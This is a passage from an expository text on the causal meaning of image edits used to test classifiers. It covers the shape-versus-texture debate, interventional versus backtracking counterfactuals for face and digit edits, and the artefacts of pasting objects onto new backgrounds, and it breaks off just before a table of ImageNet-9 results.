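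Chalupka and colleagues warn, however, that the manipulator function does not check whether the spurious correlate or any other variable stayed the same. Choosing the nearest image is only a heuristic for keeping other things fixed, and it can fail. For example, they define a bar as a complete row or column of black pixels, so whitening any one pixel in a horizontal bar removes it. If the image also has a vertical bar, whitening the pixel where the two bars cross removes both, and this edit is exactly as small as whitening any other pixel in the row.

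Whitening one pixel removes the "horizontal bar" as defined, but most people would still see a dark line with a gap in it. The edit will therefore change a behaviour that depends on complete rows, but probably not one that depends on dark lines. Keeping an edit small makes side effects less likely, but it is not evidence that only the intended feature changed.

### Two ways to the same cholesterol level

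In a well-known medical example, one name covers several manipulations. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The levels of HDL and LDL determine total cholesterol by definition, as pixels determine a feature, so total cholesterol is not a separate substance with its own effects.

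In the hypothetical figures, the probability of heart disease is 0.4 if HDL and LDL are both low, 0.1 if only HDL is high, 0.8 if only LDL is high, and 0.3 if both are high. Total cholesterol is "medium" whenever exactly one of them is high. Setting the total to medium therefore gives a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which one is high. The rate for the whole population is 0.48, so the intervention could help or harm. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 0.61, which doesn't match the result of either intervention. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single number, and would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on the total could have produced a very different one.

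Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. The most informative answer to "what does setting total cholesterol to medium do?" is then the whole range of possible effects. One could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching that level, or answer "can't tell". The ambiguity is harmless when every way has the same effect. This would be true if heart disease depended only on total cholesterol and had a probability of 0.3 at the medium level. The manipulation would still be ambiguous for another disease that depended only on HDL.

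Most features of an image are like total cholesterol. Many different pixel patterns count as "has elephant texture", and a model may respond differently to them. Suppose a tester uses an editing procedure e to give a feature F the value v, and Q(x | v, e) is the share of edited images that come out as x. The tester then measures

Σₓ f(x) · Q(x | v, e).

Q describes the editing procedure, just as the mix of HDL and LDL describes the drug. The choice of procedure doesn't matter if the model gives the same output for every image with F = v that the procedures might produce. Otherwise, the result depends on both the feature and the procedure. The long dispute over whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture shows how much the choice of procedure can matter.

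### A cat with elephant skin

The dispute grew out of an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. CNNs build up their response to an image from detectors that scan small areas of it. Many researchers believed that such networks recognised objects by shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture suggested different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin.

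Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a trained network's internal responses match the arrangement of its responses to a "content" picture and the overall statistics of its responses to a "style" picture. These statistics record which responses occur together but not where in the picture they occur. The content pictures were 160 objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and the style pictures were 48 textures, three per category. All four networks in the experiment classified every source picture correctly. The researchers combined the source pictures into 1,280 new ones and had people and networks classify each into one of the 16 categories.

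People chose the shape's category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The networks chose it far less often, from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50, which most later studies used, scored 22.1%. Other participants still gave many shape answers when told to ignore the shapes and go by texture. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that surface detail no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape's category 81% of the time, so the network's original preference for texture was not a fixed property of its architecture.

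These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither category. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

### What "texture" names

"Texture" could mean the material that covers an object. In that sense it is a latent factor, and changing it in the world would mean, for example, covering a cat in elephant skin and photographing it. The wrinkles would follow the cat's body, and the background would stay white. Style transfer instead spreads the wrinkles over the whole picture, including the background, so the result does not show a cat covered in a different material.

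Geirhos and colleagues instead defined texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which are about the same throughout the region. By this definition a crowd of bottles is a texture, though a single bottle isn't. They used pictures of this kind for man-made objects that have no distinctive surface. But the "texture" in such a picture is a repeated local shape, so a network that recognises small bottle outlines will give the "texture" answer.

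Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether the two halves of these pictures match other measures of shape by comparing which categories networks recognised well in the conflict pictures and in plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the "shape" half was correlated mainly with success on edge drawings, not silhouettes. Success with the "texture" half was also correlated with success on the pure shape tests, which suggests that some shape leaks into it. People had trouble too, especially with the textures. Their agreement about the category was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

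The scoring adds further ambiguity. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same "shape bias" as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. CNNs trained on ImageNet recognised on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the conflict pictures when they could give any answer. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to a preselected set of categories for the same pictures, the averages were 20% and 30%. Going by these averages, shape accounts for 16% of the correct answers under the first rule and 40% under the second.

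Kim and colleagues propose a replacement set of 6,000 pictures, which tests shape with categories such as clocks and hourglasses and texture with categories such as strawberries and brain coral. With no restriction on the answers, CNNs recognise 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, and people agree far better about what they see. The cues are cleaner, but shape and texture now come from different categories, so a difference between the scores could partly reflect that some categories are harder to recognise than others.

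### How much of each cue

Style transfer also makes the texture cover the whole picture, while the shape covers only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) tested whether this difference could explain the networks' answers.

Wolff and Wolff began with simple figures on a black background: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. They divided the 45 possible pairs of these ten features into nine training sets of five pairs, with each pair as one class and each feature appearing once per set, and trained a small network on each set. They then showed the networks pairs of features from different classes. For example, a network that had learned "plus sign with blue circle" as one class and "square with wavy pattern" as another might be shown a plus sign with a wavy pattern. The class it chose would show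 which feature had more influence.

Features that covered more pixels prevailed more often, whether they were shapes, textures or colours. When Wolff and Wolff made the large features small and the small ones large, the ranking reversed. A feature also prevailed less often if its colour varied during training, if it resembled another feature, or if it was missing from some examples of its class. When these factors were controlled for, the networks showed no general tendency towards shape, texture or colour.

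Wolff and Wolff then returned to the conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. They used a single ResNet-50 throughout and changed only the pictures.

| Change to the conflict pictures | Shape answers among those that matched either cue | Pictures given either category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background around the object | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, incomplete shapes left out | 72.8% | 66.5% |
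| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Making the background white was enough to turn a strong tendency towards texture into a tendency towards shape. As Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the original background, the share of texture answers rose steadily. They shrank the objects because halving an object's width and height cuts its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to half.

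This is good evidence that 22.1% was a result for one recipe and not a general measure of how much ResNet-50 relies on texture. But these edits are also ambiguous. A white background removes texture but also gives the object a crisp outline, as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge. Shrinking an object reduces its textured area and makes the texture finer. At quarter size, the network's output was one of the two categories for fewer than half of the pictures, so the 89.1% comes from a smaller and possibly unusual selection.

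Geirhos and colleagues had already tried filling plain silhouettes with textures on a white background, instead of using style transfer. The networks still favoured texture, but less than with style transfer. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside an object, such as the line between a cat's leg and its body, which style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette lacks. If they are right, "shape" is ambiguous too, because it can mean the outline with or without the inner contours.

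### Removing a cue instead

A conflict picture shows which cue prevails when two disagree, but a network might still need the losing cue in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They also suspected that the original experiment had steered people towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, so they used buttons with words in their own experiment.

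They tested twenty people and twelve networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to suppress "global shape" and a 6 × 6 grid to suppress "local shape". To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

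| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle did by far the most damage, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But they found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

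The conclusion about photographs relies on comparing the damage from shuffling and smoothing, but the two edits are not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Which edit does more damage also depends on the shuffle's grid size. For the ResNet-50 with basic training, smoothing did far less damage than the 6 × 6 shuffle but slightly more than the 3 × 3 shuffle, so the 3 × 3 comparison alone would have supported the opposite conclusion.

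It is also unclear which features the shuffle changes. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece of the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. The shuffle preserves everything inside a piece, including small contours, and destroys larger arrangements. It should barely affect a network that only counted small patches of texture, so the fall to 27.6% is evidence against the simplest version of the texture theory. But shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet and puts bits of background next to bits of the object. Burgert and colleagues list such block edges among the possible artefacts. No change in a scene would make a camera produce a picture like this, whereas an out-of-focus lens does blur fine detail.

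### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the suppression of shape and of texture on one scale. They point out that low-level measures of shape can be misleading. For example, shifting a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers its shape scores, although anyone can still recognise the object.

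Their scale measures how well the categories remain separated. A fixed procedure that involves no trained network describes each picture by its patterns of detail at several scales and positions. From the original photographs, Jiang and colleagues then work out the combinations of these descriptions that best distinguish the 16 categories. For any set of pictures, J is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a manipulation is

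SDI = 1 − J(manipulated) / J(original),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories are as separate as before and rises towards 1 as they merge.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them smoothly to suppress shape, each at many strengths. They then compared blurred and warped pictures with similar SDI values. All five CNNs in the study lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the view that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

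The new scale may not be the main reason for the reversal, however, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both manipulations. In the one comparison they report at fixed strengths, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blurring also removes more of the edges than the bilateral filter does. Burgert and colleagues found that the blur left 66% of the shape and the filter left 80%. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could therefore come from weaker contours.

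The matching depends on the choice of descriptions. Two manipulations with the same SDI do equal damage to categories as the fixed procedure describes them, but they may remove different amounts of the information that a CNN or a person could have used. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks, photographs and descriptions they used.

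### When the model's features have no name

The two sides of the argument over shape and texture may partly be giving different names to the same features, although their arguments assume that each feature is one or the other. Geirhos and colleagues also report on BagNets, networks that can't combine information across more than a small patch of the image. With patches of only 9 × 9 pixels, the right category was among a BagNet's five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same design on the repainted pictures, the figure was 10.0%. These networks can only detect features that fit in such a patch, and at that size a wrinkle in an elephant's skin is both a piece of texture and a short contour. Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the original experiment may have picked up a reliance on local shape.

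Suppose a network responds to short, dark, curved lines. Style transfer from an elephant adds such lines all over the picture, so the network seems to rely on texture. Blurring the picture erases them, which also suggests that the network relies on texture. Warping bends them, and a strong enough warp makes the network seem to rely on shape. Each test correctly measures how its own edit changes the output, but neither "texture" nor "shape" describes what the network detects.

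A tester can partly avoid this problem by describing the edit as narrowly as the procedure allows. "Elephant wrinkles at this scale over the whole picture changed the label" is a safer claim than "the network relies on texture". The tester can also change the supposed feature in several ways. If all the changes have the same effect, the feature's name is probably good enough for that model and those pictures. If they don't, the tester can divide the feature into parts, as doctors divided total cholesterol into HDL and LDL. The white backgrounds in Wolff and Wolff separate the texture around an object from the texture on it, but they also sharpen its outline. Drawing the same sharp outline while leaving the textured background in place would show how much of the jump from 21.4% to 66.3% comes from the outline alone.

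## What else changes when the cause changes

An object's outline has no effect on the background behind it, so a tester can change one and keep the other. But many factors do affect each other. For example, to test how a classifier would respond if the young man in a photograph were old, a tester has to decide whether his hair should also turn grey.

"The same picture, but with this factor different" can mean at least three things:

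- All else fixed: the factor takes its new value and every other factor keeps its old one. The man is old and his hair is as dark as before.
- An interventional counterfactual: something outside the system sets the factor, its causes stay as they were, and its effects follow. The man is old, and his hair is grey if age would have turned it grey.
- A backtracking counterfactual: the factor differs because its own causes differed, and every causal law still holds. The man is old because he was born forty years earlier, say, and anything else that depends on his year of birth may change too, such as his haircut.

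*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) uses a well-known story to show how different the answers to a counterfactual question can be. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if rifleman A had not shot? On the interventional reading, perhaps A's rifle jams, but the captain still signals, rifleman B still shoots, and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, A doesn't shoot because the captain gave no signal, and the captain gave no signal because the court gave no order. B doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives. If we change only A's shot and hold everything else fixed, the prisoner still dies, but only because his death is one of the things we held fixed.

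People use both kinds of counterfactual. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about a counterfactual's causes than when asked about its effects. So an instruction such as "make him older" doesn't specify which picture the tester wants.

A photograph shows a man's age only through his skin, his hair and the shape of his face, so holding all of these fixed while changing his age would leave the photograph unchanged. The tester therefore has to decide which visible changes count as being old and which count as side effects. Image-editing models trained for minimal change separate the two differently from models trained for physical consistency.

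### A causal model of a face

Pan and Bareinboim made the interventional reading exact for pictures. In their augmented causal model, background variables U₀ determine the labelled factors V, and further background variables U_I help to turn V into the picture I:

I = f_I(V, U_I).

U_I accounts for everything in the picture that has no label. It produces some features on its own, such as a smile, and others together with V, such as wrinkles. It may be correlated with U₀.

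Pan and Bareinboim describe an edit with a joint distribution over two pictures, P(I = i, I_x′ = i′). This is the probability that the original picture is i and that, under the same background conditions, it would have been i′ if someone had set the factor X to x′. An ideal editor who starts from picture i would sample the new picture from P(I_x′ = i′ | I = i).

Their main example has three labelled factors, each with two values. F is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Y is 1 for a young person and 0 for an old one. (One sentence in the paper has the ages the other way round, but the equations only make sense like this.) H is 1 for grey hair and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

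- Y = U_Y
- F = U_F ⊕ U_Y
- H = U_old if Y = 0, and H = U_young if Y = 1

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The background variables are independent. U_Y, U_F and U_old each equal 1 with probability 0.4, and U_young equals 1 with probability 0.2.

In this population, 60% of people are old. Men make up 60% of the old and women make up 60% of the young, because U_Y affects both age and gender. Grey hair occurs in 40% of the old and 20% of the young, because age affects hair. A photograph shows a young man without grey hair. If someone made him old, how likely would he be to have grey hair?

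### Three models and three answers

We can work out the answer by inferring the background variables from the photograph, setting Y to 0, and then running the other equations again.

The man is young, so U_Y = 1. He is a man (F = 0), so U_F must also be 1, since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. He is young and not grey, so U_young = 0. The photograph contains no information about U_old, which affects only the hair of old people. Setting Y to 0 leaves U_Y at 1, so he is still a man. His hair now depends on U_old, so it is grey with probability 0.4. This is the redraw model, because hair in old age is drawn again, independently of hair in youth.

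Pan and Bareinboim then change one detail, making hair depend on U_Y instead of Y: H = U_old if U_Y = 0, and H = U_young if U_Y = 1. We can call this the common-cause model. Without an intervention, Y and U_Y are equal, so each picture is equally likely under both models. But setting Y to 0 leaves U_Y at 1, so the man's hair still depends on U_young, which is 0, and the probability of grey hair is 0. In this model, age and grey hair have a common cause, but ageing does not cause grey hair.

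In a lasting-grey model, people with U_young = 1 are grey at any age, and old people are also grey if U_old = 1. The probability that U_old = 1 is now 0.25. The share of people who are grey is still 0.2 among the young and 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4 among the old. The man in the photograph has U_young = 0, so when he is old his hair is grey only if U_old = 1, which has probability 0.25.

It helps to imagine making 100 young people old, of whom 20 are already grey.

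| Model | Still grey, of the 20 | Newly grey, of the other 80 | Grey in total | Probability for the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 8 | 32 | 40 | 32/80 = 0.4 |
| Lasting grey | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Common cause | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0/80 = 0 |

If an experimenter could make randomly chosen people old and count how many had grey hair, the result could rule out the common-cause model. It could not distinguish between the other two models, because both give 40. They differ only in which people go grey, and testing that requires knowing how the same person would look at both ages. A simulator can provide this information, as can a text generator rerun with the same random noise, but a collection of photographs showing each person only once cannot.

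### What pictures and labels leave open

Pan and Bareinboim prove that an image counterfactual distribution can almost never be uniquely computed from pictures and their labels, however many there are. The redraw and common-cause models illustrate this, since they make the same predictions about all the data but different ones about the edit.

The second result adds a causal diagram, which shows what affects what but not how. The diagram in the example has an arrow from age to hair and a shared cause of age and gender. This rules out the common-cause model but not the lasting-grey one. Even with the diagram, the image counterfactual distribution as a whole is not identifiable, but some narrower questions have a unique answer. For example, there is no arrow from age to gender, so making a man old cannot change his gender.

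Unlabelled features also cause trouble. Suppose a fair coin U_S decides whether someone smiles. In one model, people smile if U_S = 1. In another, they smile if U_S ⊕ Y = 1. Half the young and half the old smile in both models, but making someone old never changes the expression in the first and always reverses it in the second. The second model is an absurd account of ageing, but pictures labelled only with gender, age and hair colour can't exclude it. Labelling the smiles too and omitting any arrow from age to smiling would exclude it.

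### Latent directions and latent factors

Both results apply to a popular way of editing pictures. An image generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and its developers train it until its pictures resemble real ones. To make a face older, an editor finds numbers z that reproduce the photograph, x = G(z), and a direction d along which the generator's faces look older. The edited picture is

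e(x) = G(z + a·d),

where a controls how far to move.

The direction d only describes where the generator's old-looking faces lie in relation to its young-looking ones in the space of latent variables z. It isn't a latent factor in the world like a person's age, which has causes and effects. Adding a·d to z changes the picture but not anyone's age, so it is an input edit. Its result may match that of a world intervention, but a good fit to the training pictures is no evidence that it does.

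The two models of smiling could also be two generators. They would produce the same faces with the same frequencies, so no test of how realistic the faces are could tell them apart. But changing the age variable would leave the expression unchanged in one generator and reverse it in the other.

A latent direction often reflects a correlation in the training data. In the collection of celebrity faces that Pan and Bareinboim used, 71% of the young people are women and 66% of the old people are men, so an edit that makes a face older can easily make a woman look like a man too. Two earlier generators in their comparison sometimes changed a person's gender when the edit was meant to make the face older. One of them also made an unsmiling person smile when the edit was meant only to open the mouth, although in the assumed causal diagram smiling affects the mouth and not the reverse. The evidence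 is a set of example pictures, so we can't tell how common these failures are.

### Accepting a range of answers

Since the exact distribution can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim relax the task in two ways. The editor first chooses a "care set" of labelled features that must change or stay the same in a causally consistent way. For these features, the editor then accepts any probability given by at least one model that matches the diagram and the data.

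If the care set contains only gender and age, the man must remain a man, but his hair is unconstrained. If it also contains hair colour, we can use the 100 young people to bound the probability that he turns grey. Forty of them must be grey once they are old. Between 20 and 40 people turn grey: 20 if everyone who was grey in youth stays grey, and 40 if none of them does. The probability that the man turns grey is therefore between 20/80 = 0.25 and 40/80 = 0.5. The redraw and lasting-grey models both fall within this range, but an editor who always leaves the hair alone gives a probability of 0, which does not.

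Pan and Bareinboim prove that a generator stays within such limits if its internal structure follows the diagram and it reproduces the distribution of pictures and labels. They built one and tested it on coloured handwritten digits, some with a blue bar across the top. High digits were mostly red, though neither digit nor colour affected the other. High digits and red ink each made the bar less likely.

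One task was to turn a red 3 with a bar into a 6. The digit should stay red. Under the equations that generated the data, 61.5% of red 3s and 21% of red 6s have a bar, so the bar should remain in at most 0.21/0.615 = 34% of the edits. The new generator met both requirements in all four runs. A generator that had learned only correlations tended to change the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. A third generator, which treats all the factors as independent, kept both the colour and the bar, as an editor who holds everything else fixed would.

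The independent generator did just as well as the new one at removing the bar from a green 1. The bar has no effect on the digit or its colour, so the correct result is a green 1 without a bar. When a factor has no effect on the other features, changing it while holding all else fixed gives the same picture as intervening on it.

The limits apply to shares across many edits, so no single picture of an old man with dark hair can violate them. They don't cover unlabelled features such as the smile, and they may be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

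### Changing the causes instead

An interventional counterfactual keeps the background conditions u and replaces a law, such as the equation for age, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and replaces u with other conditions u*. Usually many different u* would produce the required change, so von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "backtracking conditional", P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each u* as an alternative to u. This probability would normally be higher for conditions closer to u.

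Suppose we observed z and want to know how likely y* would be if X had been x*. The answer is

P_B(y* | x*, z) ∝ Σ P(u) · P_B(u* | u),

where the sum covers the pairs in which u produces z and u* produces both x* and y*. The sign ∝ means that we still have to divide by the total over all values of y*.

One numerical example has three equations: X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values U_X, U_Y and U_Z are 1, 1 and −1. The question is what else would have been different if Y had been 3.

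| Reading | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All else fixed | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Interventional | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_Y differs | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_X differs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking, both differ equally | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The all-else-fixed row violates two laws, since Z no longer equals X + Y − 1. Each backtracking row satisfies every law. If changes in U_X and U_Y are equally likely under the backtracking conditional, and small changes are more likely than large ones, the last row is the most probable answer.

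In the redraw model, backtracking can make the young man old only by changing U_Y from 1 to 0. If nothing else changes, then F = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, and the picture shows an old woman. This happens because U_F = 1 marks people whose gender is the less common one in their age group, and men are the minority among the young while women are the minority among the old. To get an old man, we have to change U_F as well.

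The choice of reading can matter a great deal for a test. For example, a classifier that estimates whether someone is retired might return 0.10 for the original photograph (all outputs here are invented). For an old man, it might return 0.50 without grey hair and 0.90 with it. For an old woman, it might return 0.30 without grey hair and 0.70 with it.

| Reading | Edited face | Average output |
|---|---|---|
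| All else fixed | Old man, not grey | 0.50 |
| Interventional, redraw model | Old man, grey with probability 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Backtracking, only U_Y differs | Old woman, grey with probability 0.4 | 0.46 |

Whether gender changes along with age depends on how the modeller chooses the background variables. The modeller could replace U_Y and U_F with two correlated variables, one for age and one for gender. The data and the interventional answers would stay the same, but changing only the age variable would no longer change the man's gender. So a backtracking answer needs both a defensible choice of background variables and a defensible P_B.

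Backtracking needs less causal knowledge in another respect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers if they have the same background variables and produce the same outcome for any given u. The redraw and common-cause models meet this condition, so their backtracking answers are the same, although their interventional answers are 0.4 and 0. For the same reason, we can't use backtracking to find out whether ageing turns hair grey.

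### Natural pictures and multiple changes

Backtracking is attractive for image tests mainly because it keeps the laws that produced the training data intact. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a practical version, which searches for background values u* that produce the requested change and minimise the total distance Σ wᵢ‖uᵢ* − uᵢ‖², where a larger weight wᵢ penalises changes to the i-th background variable more heavily.

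One test of backtracking used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter, because thickness affects brightness. To make a digit brighter, backtracking also made it thicker, and the result looked like the rest of the data. An intervention on brightness left the thickness unchanged and produced thin, bright strokes, which are rare in the data. Both methods gave the same result when the goal was a thicker digit, because thickness has no causes in this model apart from its own background variable.

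The method depends on having the right causal diagram. When Kladny and colleagues reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the answer for a thicker digit changed and began to depend on the weights. They also assume that no two factors share a hidden common cause, but age and gender do in Pan and Bareinboim's example.

One objection to backtracking is that it changes several factors at once. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) raises this objection using a model of credit risk based on German data. In the model's causal diagram, gender and age affect the size of a loan, and the size affects the repayment period. A classifier labels a 24-year-old woman with a loan of $4,308 over 48 months as high-risk. The task is to find the closest case that the classifier would label low-risk.

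| What the method keeps small | Age | Loan | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 24 | $4,308 | 48 |
| Change in the inputs | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Change in the background conditions | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 |
| Both, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |

Plain backtracking, in the third row, changes everything except her gender, which the researchers held fixed. Fatemi and colleagues consider this too far from her actual case to explain the decision. They propose to minimise both distances together,

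d_X(x, x*) + λ·d_U(u, u*),

where d_X measures the change in the inputs and d_U the change in the background conditions. If λ is 0, the causal model has no influence. As λ grows, the method approaches plain backtracking.

This reduces the number of changes, but someone has to choose λ, and there is little evidence that the result is better. Fatemi and colleagues argue that useful advice should keep the monthly payment near the original $90. Shortening the loan alone raises the payment to $131, and their method raises it to $124 or $112. They don't give the payment for plain backtracking, but it works out at about $76, which is closer to $90 than the others. The main drawback of plain backtracking is that it requires the woman to be three years older.

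Kladny and colleagues offer another remedy, a variant of backtracking that limits how many background variables may change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the more basic reply that backtracking is meant for diagnosis and does not replace intervention. If the question is what would have had to be different for this outcome to occur, the correct answer may include several changes.

### Choosing a reading

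The objection that other features change too is decisive when the aim is to test what a model relies on. If a tester changes only the wrinkles, the retirement classifier's output rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and neither hair nor gender contributed to the rise. The interventional figure of 0.66 includes another 0.16 from grey hair, and the backtracking figure of 0.46 mixes the effects of wrinkles, hair and gender. If two features always occur together, no change of background conditions that obeys the causal laws can separate them. This is the case in a toy example from Janzing and colleagues, where an algorithm receives two identical inputs and ignores one.

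Holding all else fixed may produce faces that the model rarely or never saw in training. It also leaves out any effect that age has on the output through other features, such as grey hair. A tester who wants to know whether a person's age affects the output by any route needs the interventional reading.

The interventional reading also suits most forecasts. If something will change a factor but not its causes, as when someone walks a cow to the beach, the forecast has to include the effects of that change. For the young man, the range from 0.25 to 0.5 for grey hair gives an output between 0.60 and 0.70. The average over all young people doesn't depend on who goes grey, since the redraw and lasting-grey models both give 40 in 100. However, unlabelled features that share a cause with age can make even that average impossible to determine.

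A forecaster should also ask what will cause the factor to change. If a company's customers become older because it opens branches in towns where many people retire, the new customers may also have different incomes, clothes and cameras. An intervention on age alone would leave out these other differences. A backtracking counterfactual could include them, but photographs of the new customers would be better evidence than either.

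When the inputs have to look natural, backtracking is the best of the three, because every u* gives an input that the modelled process could produce. Such an input can still be very rare. Fatemi and colleagues prove that if each equation is invertible in its own background variable, the interventional answer is always one of the backtracking solutions. A thin, bright digit, for example, needs only an extreme background value for brightness. To avoid such cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a backtracking conditional that favours conditions which are common as well as close:

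P_B(u* | u) ∝ P(u*)^α · exp(−β·d(u*, u)).

Here d is the distance between the two sets of conditions, and α and β set the weight of each consideration. If the requested combination violates the causal laws, no backtracking counterfactual exists for any choice of α and β. A cat with elephant skin probably violates them, so a tester who wants to see how a network classifies one has to make the picture by intervention.

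## Background swaps and removed objects in photographs

Most tests of context use ordinary objects in unusual places. The quickest way to make such a picture is to cut the object out of one photograph and paste it onto another. If m is a mask that equals 1 on the object's pixels and 0 everywhere else, the composite is

x′ = m · g(h₁, u₁) + (1 − m) · g(h₂, u₂).

Here g is the camera, h₁ and u₁ describe the scene the object came from, and h₂ and u₂ describe the scene that now surrounds it. A real photograph of the object in its new place would be a single g(h, u), in which the place can affect the object's pixels and the object can affect the pixels around it, but neither can happen in the composite.

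### What pasting leaves behind

Suppose a tester cuts a cow out of a pasture photographed in the late afternoon and pastes it onto a beach photographed at noon.

| Leftover | How it shows in the composite | Latent factor it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Light direction | One flank is bright, although the sun is high over the beach | The sun's position over the pasture |
| Light colour | The back is orange and the belly slightly green | The afternoon sunlight, and the grass that reflected it upwards |
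| Shadow | The sand under the cow is as bright as the rest | Whether a cow stood on the beach (it didn't) |
| Reflections | The cow's eye reflects a field, and the wet sand reflects no cow | The surroundings in the pasture, and again the absence of a cow from the beach |
| Edges | A thin green fringe runs between the hairs | The ground in the pasture |
| Scale | The cow is as tall as a beach hut that seems equally far away | The distance from the camera to the cow, and the lens |
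| Perspective | The cow's back is visible, although the beach camera was near the ground | The height and tilt of the pasture camera |
| Focus | The cow is sharp, but the pebbles at its feet are blurred | The distance at which each camera focused, and its aperture |

A tester who can estimate the distances can resize the cow, but can't correct the perspective, because the pasture camera never recorded the parts of the cow that a lower camera would have seen. Copying the cow's shadow along with the cow puts a shadow on the sand, but it points the wrong way. The cow's edges also depend on how the tester cut it out, which is not part of either scene.

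Traces left by an edit can make a tester overestimate or underestimate how much a network relies on the background. The network may fail on a composite because the image looks unlike any photograph, which leads to an overestimate. A green fringe left around a cow may help the network recognise the cow, since cows often stand on grass, and the tester will then underestimate the reliance.

### The same-class comparison

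Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, estimated how much pasting itself lowers a model's accuracy and subtracted that amount. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. They cut out each object using GrabCut, an algorithm that traces outlines. To make an empty background, they removed the rectangle containing the object from another picture and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of that picture.

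They then pasted each object onto two kinds of background. In the "same-class" pictures, a dog got the background of another dog picture. In the "random-class" pictures, the background came from a class chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns are calculated by subtracting values in the others.

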